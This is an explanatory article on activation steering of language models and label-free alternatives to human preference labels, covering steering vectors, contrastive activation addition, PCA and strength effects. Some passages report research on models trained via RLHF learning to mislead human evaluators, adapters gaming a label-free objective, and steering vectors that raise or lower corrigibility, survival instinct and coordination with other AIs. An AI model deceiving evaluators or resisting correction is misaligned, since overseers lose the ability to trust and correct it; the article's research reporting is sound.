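# Steering language models through their activations without human preference labels

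## Activations, steering vectors and preference labels

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while predicting what comes next in a text. Researchers have found that adding one fixed list of numbers to these activations can make a model write more cheerfully, refuse requests more often, or bring up weddings in any conversation. This doesn't change the model's trained parameters or the wording of the user's request.

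To steer a model, someone first has to find the list of numbers to add to its activations. The list could come from preference labels, which are human judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers already use these labels to shape models' behaviour. Label-free methods find the list without them, though a person may still write a pair of prompts, name a concept or pick the most useful result from a batch.

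### From text to prediction

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer, according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), and has thousands in current models. The vector then passes through 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it. The running total is called the residual stream, a way of picturing the network that Jurafsky and Martin take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation, or hidden state, is the value of that total for one token at one layer.

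Each layer makes two updates. The first comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The vector for "it" starts out the same in every sentence, and attention mixes in information from "chicken" and "road", the two things it might refer to. The second update comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Writing h for the activation and ℓ for the layer:

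h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The transformer applies layer normalisation before each update and again after the last one. This step shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned gain and offset. It explains much of what goes wrong when people steer too strongly.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix holds one read-out vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final activation by each read-out vector, entry by entry, and sums the products to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

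### Adding a vector

Steering interrupts this process at one layer and replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is a list of numbers as long as h, and the steering strength α is a single number that sets how far to move. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in 2023 and describe it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. In one example, v is the model's activations on the word "Love" minus its activations on the word "Hate". Their model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, and with a declaration of love when the vector was added.

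Steering requires choosing which layer's activations to change. The effect is usually strongest around the middle layers, but when Turner and colleagues tested a wedding vector across the layers of GPT-2-XL, an older model, it worked best at about layer 6. At that layer, over 90% of outputs were about weddings, compared with roughly 2% without steering.

Steering methods also differ in the token positions where they add the vector. Activation Addition adds its vector only at the start of the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add theirs at every position of the prompt and mention using only the last token as another option. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe adding the vector to every token the model generates. Results from one of these choices may not carry over to another.

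### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two numbers. A user asks whether a plan is sound, and just before the model produces the first word of its answer the final activation is h = (3, 1). Let the read-out vector for the token "No" be u = (0.5, 1). The score of "No" is then

3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

Now steer with v = (−1, 2) at strength α = 2. The activation becomes h′ = (3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (1, 5), and the score of "No" becomes

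1 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 5.5

The score has risen by 3. The same figure comes from multiplying v by u, which gives 1.5, and then by α. In general,

u·h′ = u·h + α(u·v)

so at this last step the score moves in a straight line as α grows, and the slope u·v measures how far the steering vector points the same way as the token's read-out vector.

A token's probability depends on its score relative to the scores of the other tokens. If "Yes" is the only other token, with read-out vector (1, 0), steering lowers its score from 3 to 1, and softmax gives "No" a probability of 38% before steering and 99% after. A token with read-out vector (0.4, 0.2) would keep its score of 1.4 at every steering strength, because that vector is at right angles to v. Few read-out vectors in a real vocabulary are at right angles to v, so steering towards "No" also unintentionally shifts the scores of thousands of other tokens.

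Steering is more complicated in practice because the vector is usually added at a middle layer and then affects the output in two ways. The residual stream carries it directly to the final layer, as in the example, and it also changes what the later layers compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues combine the two effects by writing the steered scores as the unembedding of LN(h + αv + R(α)), where LN is layer normalisation and R(α) collects the changes in what the later layers add. Because of R and LN, the scores are no longer linear in α.

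### Why too much strength produces gibberish

Two prompts might have activations (3, 1) and (1, −3) in the toy model. These are at right angles, so the model can easily tell the prompts apart. Steering both with the same v at α = 100 gives (−97, 201) and (−99, 197). Normalising these, which in two dimensions can mean dividing each vector by its length, gives (−0.43, 0.90) and (−0.45, 0.89). Both vectors now point almost in the direction of v, and little of the difference between the prompts remains.

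Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a full transformer. Layer normalisation keeps R(α) bounded, so as α grows the scores converge to the unembedding of the normalised steering vector, whatever the user typed. At α = 200, the top tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for a "medical" vector included "cardiovascular" and "clinical". A model that draws every next word from the same short list cannot write coherent sentences. At some strengths the most likely token was a dash or a full stop rather than a relevant word.

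The damage starts well before that limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which a concept is a set of tokens and training is perfect. As α rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a peak and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. This leaves a useful middle range, where the target words are still gaining probability and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. Near zero, the average prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of α, so small edits add very little error, and doubling a small edit quadruples the added error. The model assumes that each context carries a single concept, which is not true of real text, so their measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem. On a million tokens of web text, the error formed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in every model they tested, and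 it levelled off at large strengths, where the output no longer depended on the input.

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, steering reduced fluency much more on one collection of prompts than on another. They used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, at the same layer and strength, to make a model less toxic on both collections. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. On one collection, the toxicity score fell from 0.127 to 0.101 and perplexity rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On the other, taken from the message board /pol/, toxicity fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

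According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the appropriate value of α varies substantially between concepts and between prompts, and practitioners often find it by generating full answers at many strengths and checking them afterwards. Some add safeguards, such as shrinking the steered activation back to its original length, as in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026). Im and Li search between 0.5 and 3, and Turner and colleagues usually between 3 and 20, but strengths from different papers are not comparable because α multiplies a vector whose length differs from one method to the next.

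### The assumption that concepts are directions

The usual explanation for why adding the same vector to every activation can steer a model is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a three-neuron model. If the model's activations on many texts about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35), the arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the "cat" direction, and moving the activations along it should make the output more cat-like.

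Many steering methods rely on this hypothesis without testing it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty papers that use it to justify their tools. It distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version is false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, and other models represent the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "one day later".

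The weak version, which covers only some features, is hard to refute because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. They also suggest separating two questions: whether a simple classifier can read the feature from the activations, and whether the model uses that feature to produce its output. Steering helps answer the second question, and Turner and colleagues take its success as evidence that models use such directions, at least in the limited contexts they examined. The main proofs that concepts form directions cover only the final layer, but steering tends to work best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

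### Steering, prompting and retraining

Prompting also changes a model's activations, since every word of the prompt passes through the same layers. But a steering vector takes up no room in the model's input, and the user can raise or lower α by any amount, whereas a prompt can be adjusted only by changing its text. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company that sells its model as an online service may not give. A user with that access can combine steering with prompting.

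Training changes the weights, the parameters that determine how each layer computes its updates, and the change persists for every later user until someone undoes it. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can turn it off between requests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering also usually needs less data. Training is more flexible. Turner and colleagues doubt, for example, that adding vectors could teach a model a new skill. Some methods combine the two approaches, though. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that use a direction in activation space as a target for training a small set of additional weights, known as an adapter.

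When developers train a model to behave well, much of the guidance comes from preference labels. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. One answer says that it can help but may make you smell, and the other says that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics and so should work. An annotator labels the first as better. The annotator only needs to know how to recognise a good answer, not how to write one. According to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the technique exists because people can easily judge whether a model meets many goals that they could not write down as an exact formula.

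Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the labels to train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. A larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points corresponds to 88%. The developers then adjust the language model's weights towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model. It uses the probabilities that the starting model and the model being trained assign to each answer, and changes the weights so that the chosen answers become more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while still limiting drift from the starting model.

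Both procedures run on human judgements, and some researchers want to do without them.

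## What takes the place of preference labels

Researchers who want to do without preference labels worry that people can't reliably judge work beyond their own competence, and that a model trained on people's approval may learn to look good without being any better.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer couldn't tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. To study this problem with existing models, they used a weak model in place of the human. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 outperformed that model and typically closed about half of the gap between them on standard language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. They concluded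 that reinforcement learning from human feedback may scale poorly to models more capable than people.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence for the second worry. A model trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, the model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On question answering, evaluators often marked themselves unsure, because this training did not reward convincing explanations.

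In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) treats both worries as reasons to learn to steer models without preference labels. The method trains a small adapter from two contrasting words, "honest" and "dishonest".

Such methods can only work if the model already has some grasp of the concept, and evidence suggests that it often does. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code follows the user's instructions, so a supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, using instead the labels that fitted together best according to the model itself. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on production-grade human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.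 The researchers retrained the model rather than steering it, but the result shows that a model's own judgements can sometimes replace human ones.

### Can an objective without labels be gamed?

Clark also argues that objectives which don't refer to human judgement "cannot be gamed by optimizing for human approval". This is true, but a model trained on such an objective may still raise its score in other ways without doing what the developer wanted.

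Suppose the activations in the two-number toy model gain a third number that no read-out vector uses. The activation is (3, 1, 0) after an honest prompt and (2.9, 1.1, 0) after a dishonest one, and training rewards an adapter for moving the two apart. The adapter can set the third number to +50 for the first and −50 for the second. This increases the distance between them from 0.14 to 100, so the adapter earns a large reward. But the scores of "Yes" and "No" don't change, so the model gives the same answers as before. Layer normalisation would change the scores, but it wouldn't make the model honest or dishonest. The large third number would shrink the other two, and both tokens would end up with a probability of about 50%.

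Clark's adapters built with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, either failed to learn or scored well on the objective without giving control in both directions. The absence of labels didn't prevent these shortcuts, so Clark's final version penalises movement outside a chosen part of activation space and limits how far the probabilities of the next word can shift.

A label-free method can also pick up a real concept other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that try to get a model to tell true statements from false ones without labels. They took school maths problems, each with a right and a wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most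 methods. Adding stray punctuation to one solution instead left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing one solution's tense left most within 2.

Another test used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, the answers of almost every method matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The only exceptions were a group of methods that combined many directions.

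The maths result weakens Clark's argument, because the distracting feature was a kind of approval. Training can settle on approval even when the objective leaves it out, since models learn from human text to represent who agrees with what. Canavan and colleagues tested probes and prompts, not steering, but steering methods that start from the same signals could make the same mistake. They also warn that people most need label-free methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

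### Six sources of signal

The table orders the alternatives by how much a person supplies to build the edit. The ordering is rough because, for example, a large text collection contains millions of human choices, though nobody made them with steering in mind.

| What a person supplies | What the method uses as its signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few prompts and no target behaviour | How much a vector changes the model's later activations | A search for the vectors with the largest effect |
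| A large collection of unlabelled text | Patterns that recur in the activations | A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few reusable features |
| Two words that name an axis | The difference between activations on prompts that are otherwise the same | AntiPaSTO, which trains an adapter on this difference |
| Statements with no answers attached | The consistency of the model's own judgements | Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives contradictory statements opposite scores |
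| The name of a behaviour, for which another model writes or grades examples | The difference between examples of the behaviour and of its opposite | Contrastive activation addition with questions from GPT-4 |
| Pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected | The difference between average activations on the two kinds of answer | PaLRS, which turns preference pairs into a steering vector |

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) notes that almost all activation steering methods require contrasting samples, and calls this an inherent limitation. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), people usually write these samples by hand, as questions with one answer for each side. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of examples as one of the main differences between methods. Activation Addition needs a single pair of examples, while contrastive activation addition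 needs many.

### Labels for behaviours and labels for preferences

Researchers differ in how they describe the labels in contrastive activation addition. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds the method from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once ending with the letter for "yes" and once with the letter for "no", and averaged the differences between the two activations over many questions.

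Clark classes this as a supervised method that relies on preference pairs, since people decide which answer counts as positive. But Panickssery and colleagues studied behaviours such as hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a preference for small immediate rewards. In their hallucination set, the positive answer is the invented one, which nobody would prefer. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) defines the positive answer as the one that shows more of the described behaviour, and Im and Li describe it in much the same way. Both descriptions predate Clark's paper.

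These labels mark a behaviour and don't rank the answers, so they aren't preference labels. But Clark is right that the method takes far more human input than choosing two words, because someone has to decide which answer shows the behaviour for every question in the set. Clark compares choosing two words to naming the centres of two clusters without labelling each point.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Anyone can see which answer agrees to use more slang, without deciding whether a model should agree. Labelling a hallucination requires knowing which answer is true, so the worry about labellers judging beyond their competence applies just as it does to preferences. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write the hallucination questions, so those labels are only as good as GPT-4's knowledge.

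PaLRS is a borderline case because it uses preference pairs but does no training. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, took 100 questions from an existing dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They subtracted the model's average activation on the rejected answers from its average on the chosen ones, and repeated this for several layers and token positions. They kept the candidate vector that best matched the average activation on the chosen answers, rescaled it and added it to the model's activations while the model ran. The arithmetic is similar to that of contrastive activation addition, but the labels mark which answer is preferred.

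With a vector from maths preferences, the smallest of five models went from 34% to 41% on a set of school maths problems, and the model that gained least went from 75% to 77%. With a vector from coding preferences, one model rose from 15% to 23% on a programming test, and another from 78% to 80%. Scores on unrelated tests mostly changed little, but one model lost about 3% of its average score on them with the maths vector.

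La Cava and Tagarelli also report that PaLRS beat direct preference optimisation (DPO) on both tasks and took about a tenth of the time. But they trained DPO on the same 100 pairs, and developers normally use thousands. The comparison therefore shows that steering works well with very little data, but it doesn't show that steering would beat preference training at its usual scale. They also reported results for the best configuration they found for each model.

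These pairs are unusual preference labels because the maths dataset sorts answers by whether they are correct, not by people's taste. PaLRS may not do as well with preferences about qualities such as tone or tact.

### Where people still decide

Even without preference labels, somebody has to choose the axis, and Clark acknowledges that people supply the contrast between "honest" and "dishonest". They also choose the sentences around the two words, since the method learns from the whole prompt.

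The next step is to find out which way the direction points. In Clark's method, a strength of +1 can make the model either more or less honest, depending on the random starting point of training, so Clark determines the sign afterwards with a small validation set. This takes few labels if the direction sorts examples well. If a direction sorts 80% of examples correctly when it points the right way, a majority vote over five labelled examples picks the right sign 94% of the time. If it sorts only 55% correctly, the same vote is right 59% of the time.

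Choosing a direction's sign from labels can also make a useless direction look better than it is. If a direction is right on 40% of the examples, its reverse is right on 60%, so picking the better of the two after seeing the labels always gives at least 50%. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign this way for their label-free probes, and include random directions as a baseline.

The layer and the steering strength usually come from labelled data too. For each behaviour, *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) uses 50 validation questions to choose both and 50 others to measure the result. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where one of their methods did best on the original maths problems, whose answers they knew. La Cava and Tagarelli searched a grid of strengths and found that the best one varied with the model and the task, and that the full strength of 1.0 was too much for every model.

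Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and compared the effects on the held-out test questions, so their reported results may be slightly inflated. The inflation is probably small, because the best layers were nearly the same for all the behaviours they tested.

When a method has no target behaviour, the human work comes at the end. A search may return hundreds of vectors, and somebody has to read what the model writes when steered with each one, decide which are interesting, and name those. Sparse autoencoder features require the same work because they come without names.

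Evaluation adds more judgement. Clark tests honesty steering on 1,360 moral dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas dataset, whose creators had marked which values support or oppose each action. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. GPT-4 learned partly from preference labels, so a vector can be built without such labels and still be evaluated by a model trained on them.

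Preference labels may also have shaped the model before anyone steers it. Panickssery and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback. Clark's method changed none of the answers to the honesty questions in the base version of OLMo 3, an open model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It changed about 5% of the answers after the model was trained on example responses, and about 3% after further training on preferences. These are small effects in one family of models, but they suggest that label-free steering can depend on earlier human teaching, which need not consist of preference labels.

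A model steered without preference labels has still learned from text that people wrote. Burns and colleagues count this as a weakness of their experiment. Their models had seen human-level work during pretraining, which may make human-level ability easier to draw out than superhuman ability.

Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar argument about computer vision. An image search for "cup" mostly returns cups with their handles on the right, so a model that learns from unlabelled web images also learns how people like to photograph cups. Some researchers reply that every learning system depends on human choices, so the word "unsupervised" is a matter of semantics. Lao agrees about the choices and concludes that researchers should therefore state them. The paper proposes a short checklist covering the pretrained models used, how people selected the data, and whether they tuned anything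 on the evaluation data. Panickssery and colleagues would have to list their search for the best layer under the last item.

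## Directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts

The simplest of these methods need no training. They subtract the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another, as in the "Love" minus "Hate" example. Several versions of this subtraction have appeared since 2023, and the choice of version can determine whether the vector captures the intended behaviour or something incidental, such as the letter that labels an answer.

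### One pair of prompts

Activation Addition uses a single pair. For a positive prompt p₊ and a negative prompt p₋, the steering vector at layer ℓ is

v = h_ℓ(p₊) − h_ℓ(p₋)

Here h_ℓ covers every token of a prompt, so v holds a separate vector for each position. If one prompt is shorter, the user pads it on the right with spaces until the lengths match. The user then adds αv, position by position, to the activations at the start of a new prompt.

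Adding the difference between two prompts' activations does more than add an extra word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 made the model's replies abusive. Adding the difference between the two words' initial vectors, taken before any layer had processed them, at the same layer had little or no effect. Most of the steering therefore comes from what the first 20 layers compute from the words.

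Turner and colleagues initially reported that the method gave the best results of any on reducing toxicity and on one kind of sentiment control. The ICLR 2025 version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* withdrew that claim after a comparison with newer methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the two toxicity tests, the best rival reduced toxicity by 29% and 37%, while steering reduced it by 20% and 6%. When asked to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, the steered model succeeded 40% of the time, up from 21%, but its text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 17 to 29. The best rival succeeded 47% of the time with no loss of fluency.

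The example completions in the paper are more impressive than these averages, partly because Turner and colleagues tried pairs until they found ones that worked, then showed the best of three completions for each.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair captures whatever happens to differ between two particular prompts. Contrastive activation addition reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs:

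v = (1/N) Σ [h_ℓ(qᵢ, aᵢ₊) − h_ℓ(qᵢ, aᵢ₋)]

Here qᵢ is a multiple-choice question, and aᵢ₊ and aᵢ₋ are the letters of the answers that do and don't show the behaviour. The activations come from the position of the answer letter. Averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one, so many papers call the method difference of means.

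Panickssery and colleagues chose this format because the two prompts differ by a single token. That token differs both in its letter, "A" or "B", and in whether it is the positive or the negative answer. When they plotted the activations, those for "A" and "B" always formed separate groups. Groups based on the behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the smaller model, they appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

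"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" (2023) tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to let developers change the model, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability to 0.45. For hallucination, adding the vector raised the score from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.42. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect, and the score fell in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted.

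They also checked whether steering damaged general knowledge. On a reformatted version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

Multiple-choice results don't always carry over to open-ended answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4's average rating of corrigibility in open-ended answers rose from 2.8 to 4.7 out of 10 with the vector, but the rating for refusal stayed at 4.6 with the vector either added or subtracted.

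### The first principal component

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for the direction along which many paired differences vary most. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds such directions. Given differences d₁ to d_N, it first subtracts their average and then picks

v = the unit vector u for which u·d₁, …, u·d_N have the largest variance

One method finds a direction for honesty by telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person and following each instruction with the same statement. It cuts the statement off after each token in turn, so one sentence supplies many pairs. It then subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the first principal component of the differences as the direction. The order of subtraction is reversed in every other pair, which matters a great deal to the result.

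"Representation Engineering" found directions for concepts such as truthfulness without using matched prompts. It asked the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in each of a set of answers, paired the answers at random and applied PCA to the differences between their activations. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction, so the paper used a few labelled examples to choose it.

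The honesty direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples with over 90% accuracy, but steering with it worked less well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding the direction raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from 31% to 34%, and of the 13-billion-parameter version from 36% to 42%. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 48% and 54%, by computing a new difference in activations for every question from two prompts that asked for truthful and untruthful answers. This took more than three times as much computation, because the model had to process each input several times.

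### When the mean and the principal component disagree

Suppose that activations have two numbers again. The first depends only on the answer's letter and the second only on the behaviour. There are four contrast pairs. In the first two, "A" is the positive answer, and in the other two it is "B". The differences are

(1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−1, 2)

The mean is (0, 2). The letter cancels out, and the vector points purely along the behaviour.

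PCA first subtracts that mean, which leaves (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). All the remaining variation is in the first number, so the first principal component is (1, 0). Steering with it would make the model choose "A" more often without affecting the behaviour. PCA discards the behaviour because it changes by the same amount in every pair.

Now reverse the second and fourth differences, as Zou and colleagues did. The list becomes

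(1, 2), (−1, −2), (−1, 2), (1, −2)

The mean is now zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The variance is 1 in the first number and 4 in the second, and the first principal component is (0, 1), the behaviour direction. PCA finds this direction only because the behaviour has a larger effect than the letter. If the letter changed the first number by 3 instead of 1, its variance would be 9 and the first principal component would be the letter direction again. The mean difference would still be (0, 2).

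*EasySteer* (2025), a framework for running steered models, offers one version that applies PCA directly to the differences and another that first subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two activations. Subtracting the midpoint puts the two activations at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, which has the same effect as reversing half of the differences. Two researchers who both report using PCA on contrast pairs may therefore get perpendicular vectors from the same data.

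### What a pair must hold fixed

Averaging removes only the differences that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. In the example above, if "A" were the positive answer in three pairs out of four, the mean would be (0.5, 2), and steering would also push the model towards "A". In general, a fraction 2p − 1 of the letter's effect remains, where p is the share of pairs in which "A" is positive. A difference that appears in every pair remains in full, however many pairs there are. If every honest answer were also longer than its dishonest counterpart, the vector would represent length as well as honesty.

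Turner and colleagues subtracted activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added the result to a prompt about where people go to see the tower. GPT-2-XL answered "the Vatican" and went on to describe St Peter's dome. The vector seems to have encoded Rome in general as well as the tower's new location. When they paired "Love" with a blank prompt instead of "Hate", steering failed, and the model still completed "I hate you because" with insults. "Love" and "Hate" are both single words for strong feelings, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they have in common, while subtracting a blank prompt cancels much less.

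When researchers don't have matched pairs, a common substitute, described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over examples of the behaviour. If a fraction f of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is (1 − f) times the difference between the average for those examples and the average for the rest, so it has the same direction as the ordinary mean difference but is shorter. Examples with and without the behaviour may also differ in topic or style, which matched pairs would have held constant.

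### Why researchers read the last token

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) takes activations from that token because it probably holds most of the context. The model also predicts its next word from that position.

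The position of the right token varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading a fixed position often captured padding or the end-of-sequence marker, so the researchers switched to the closing bracket after the answer letter and adjusted the position for each model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also sets the position relative to the answer, because different models split the same text into different tokens.

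Activations at the last token can also reflect information the researcher doesn't want. Zou and colleagues used their method to judge which of two scenarios was happier, and then added a user's comment suggesting a random answer. With activations from the last token, accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 79% to 68%. With activations from the word "happiness" earlier in the prompt, it fell only from 77% to 75%.

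In longer responses, the behaviour is less clearly tied to a single token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of each text. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), researchers still combine the activations of a response's tokens in several ways.

### Comparing the methods

Im and Li proved that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive counterparts in average squared error. For a vector v, this error is the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² over all pairs, where h₊ and h₋ are the positive and negative activations in a pair. Setting its derivative to zero gives v = the average of h₊ − h₋. The proof concerns only distances between activations, and the vector that minimizes this error may not have the largest effect on what the model writes.

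They therefore tested the methods on Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, always steering at layer 13 and choosing the strength on separate validation questions. A third method, inference-time intervention, trains a classifier to separate positive from negative activations and steers with the classifier's weights. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows each behaviour.

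| Behaviour | Mean difference | First principal component | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision theory puzzle) | 65.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 55.8 |

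The mean difference performed best on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the first principal component was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated positive from negative answers. The answer letter is a likely cause, as in the worked example, because Im and Li subtracted every pair in the same order. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against the original procedure, which reversed half of the differences.

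Vector length may also explain part of the gap. Im and Li scaled the principal component to a length of one and tried strengths only up to 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. They found that the classifier's vector pointed in much the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter, and they attribute its weaker results to the shorter length. A wider search over strengths might have narrowed the gap.

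In open-ended answers, the mean difference had the largest effect on four of the seven behaviours and the classifier on the other three, sometimes by a wide margin. For corrigibility, the gap in GPT-4's ratings between positive and negative steering was 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the mean difference.

Zou and colleagues found a similar ranking in 2023 when they looked for a direction that represents how pleasant a scenario is. The mean difference did best overall. PCA also worked well because the scenarios in that dataset varied mainly in how pleasant they were, so the direction with the most variance was the one they wanted. A direction from logistic regression, another kind of classifier, sorted the scenarios most accurately, but steering with it hardly changed what the model wrote.

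Im and Li also found a serious weakness in the mean difference. On test questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, steering towards that answer made it less likely for all seven behaviours, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. The vector is the right size to move a negative activation to the positive side, so an activation that starts on the positive side may overshoot. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) also notes that the method adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present.

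### How strength changes the output

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the rise and fall of token probabilities under stronger steering follows from a short formula. Each token z has a score M(z), which is its average log probability in the positive contexts minus its average log probability in the negative ones. In their simplified model, steering with a mean-difference vector changes the probabilities to

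p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

where the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. "Joyful" starts with a probability of 10% and has M = 2, "happy" starts at 30% with M = 1, and "table" starts at 60% with M = −1. At α = 1, the probabilities are 42%, 46% and 12%. At α = 3, they are 87%, 13% and 0.1%. "Happy" gains probability at first because its score is above the vocabulary's probability-weighted average. As steering moves probability towards high-scoring tokens, that average rises past 1, and "happy" starts to lose probability while "joyful" continues to gain it. Only the token with the highest score keeps gaining probability as α increases.

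The same scores determine how much steering damages ordinary predictions. For small α, the added error is α²/2 times the variance of M(z), averaged over contexts. At the same strength, a vector whose scores vary more across tokens therefore does more damage.

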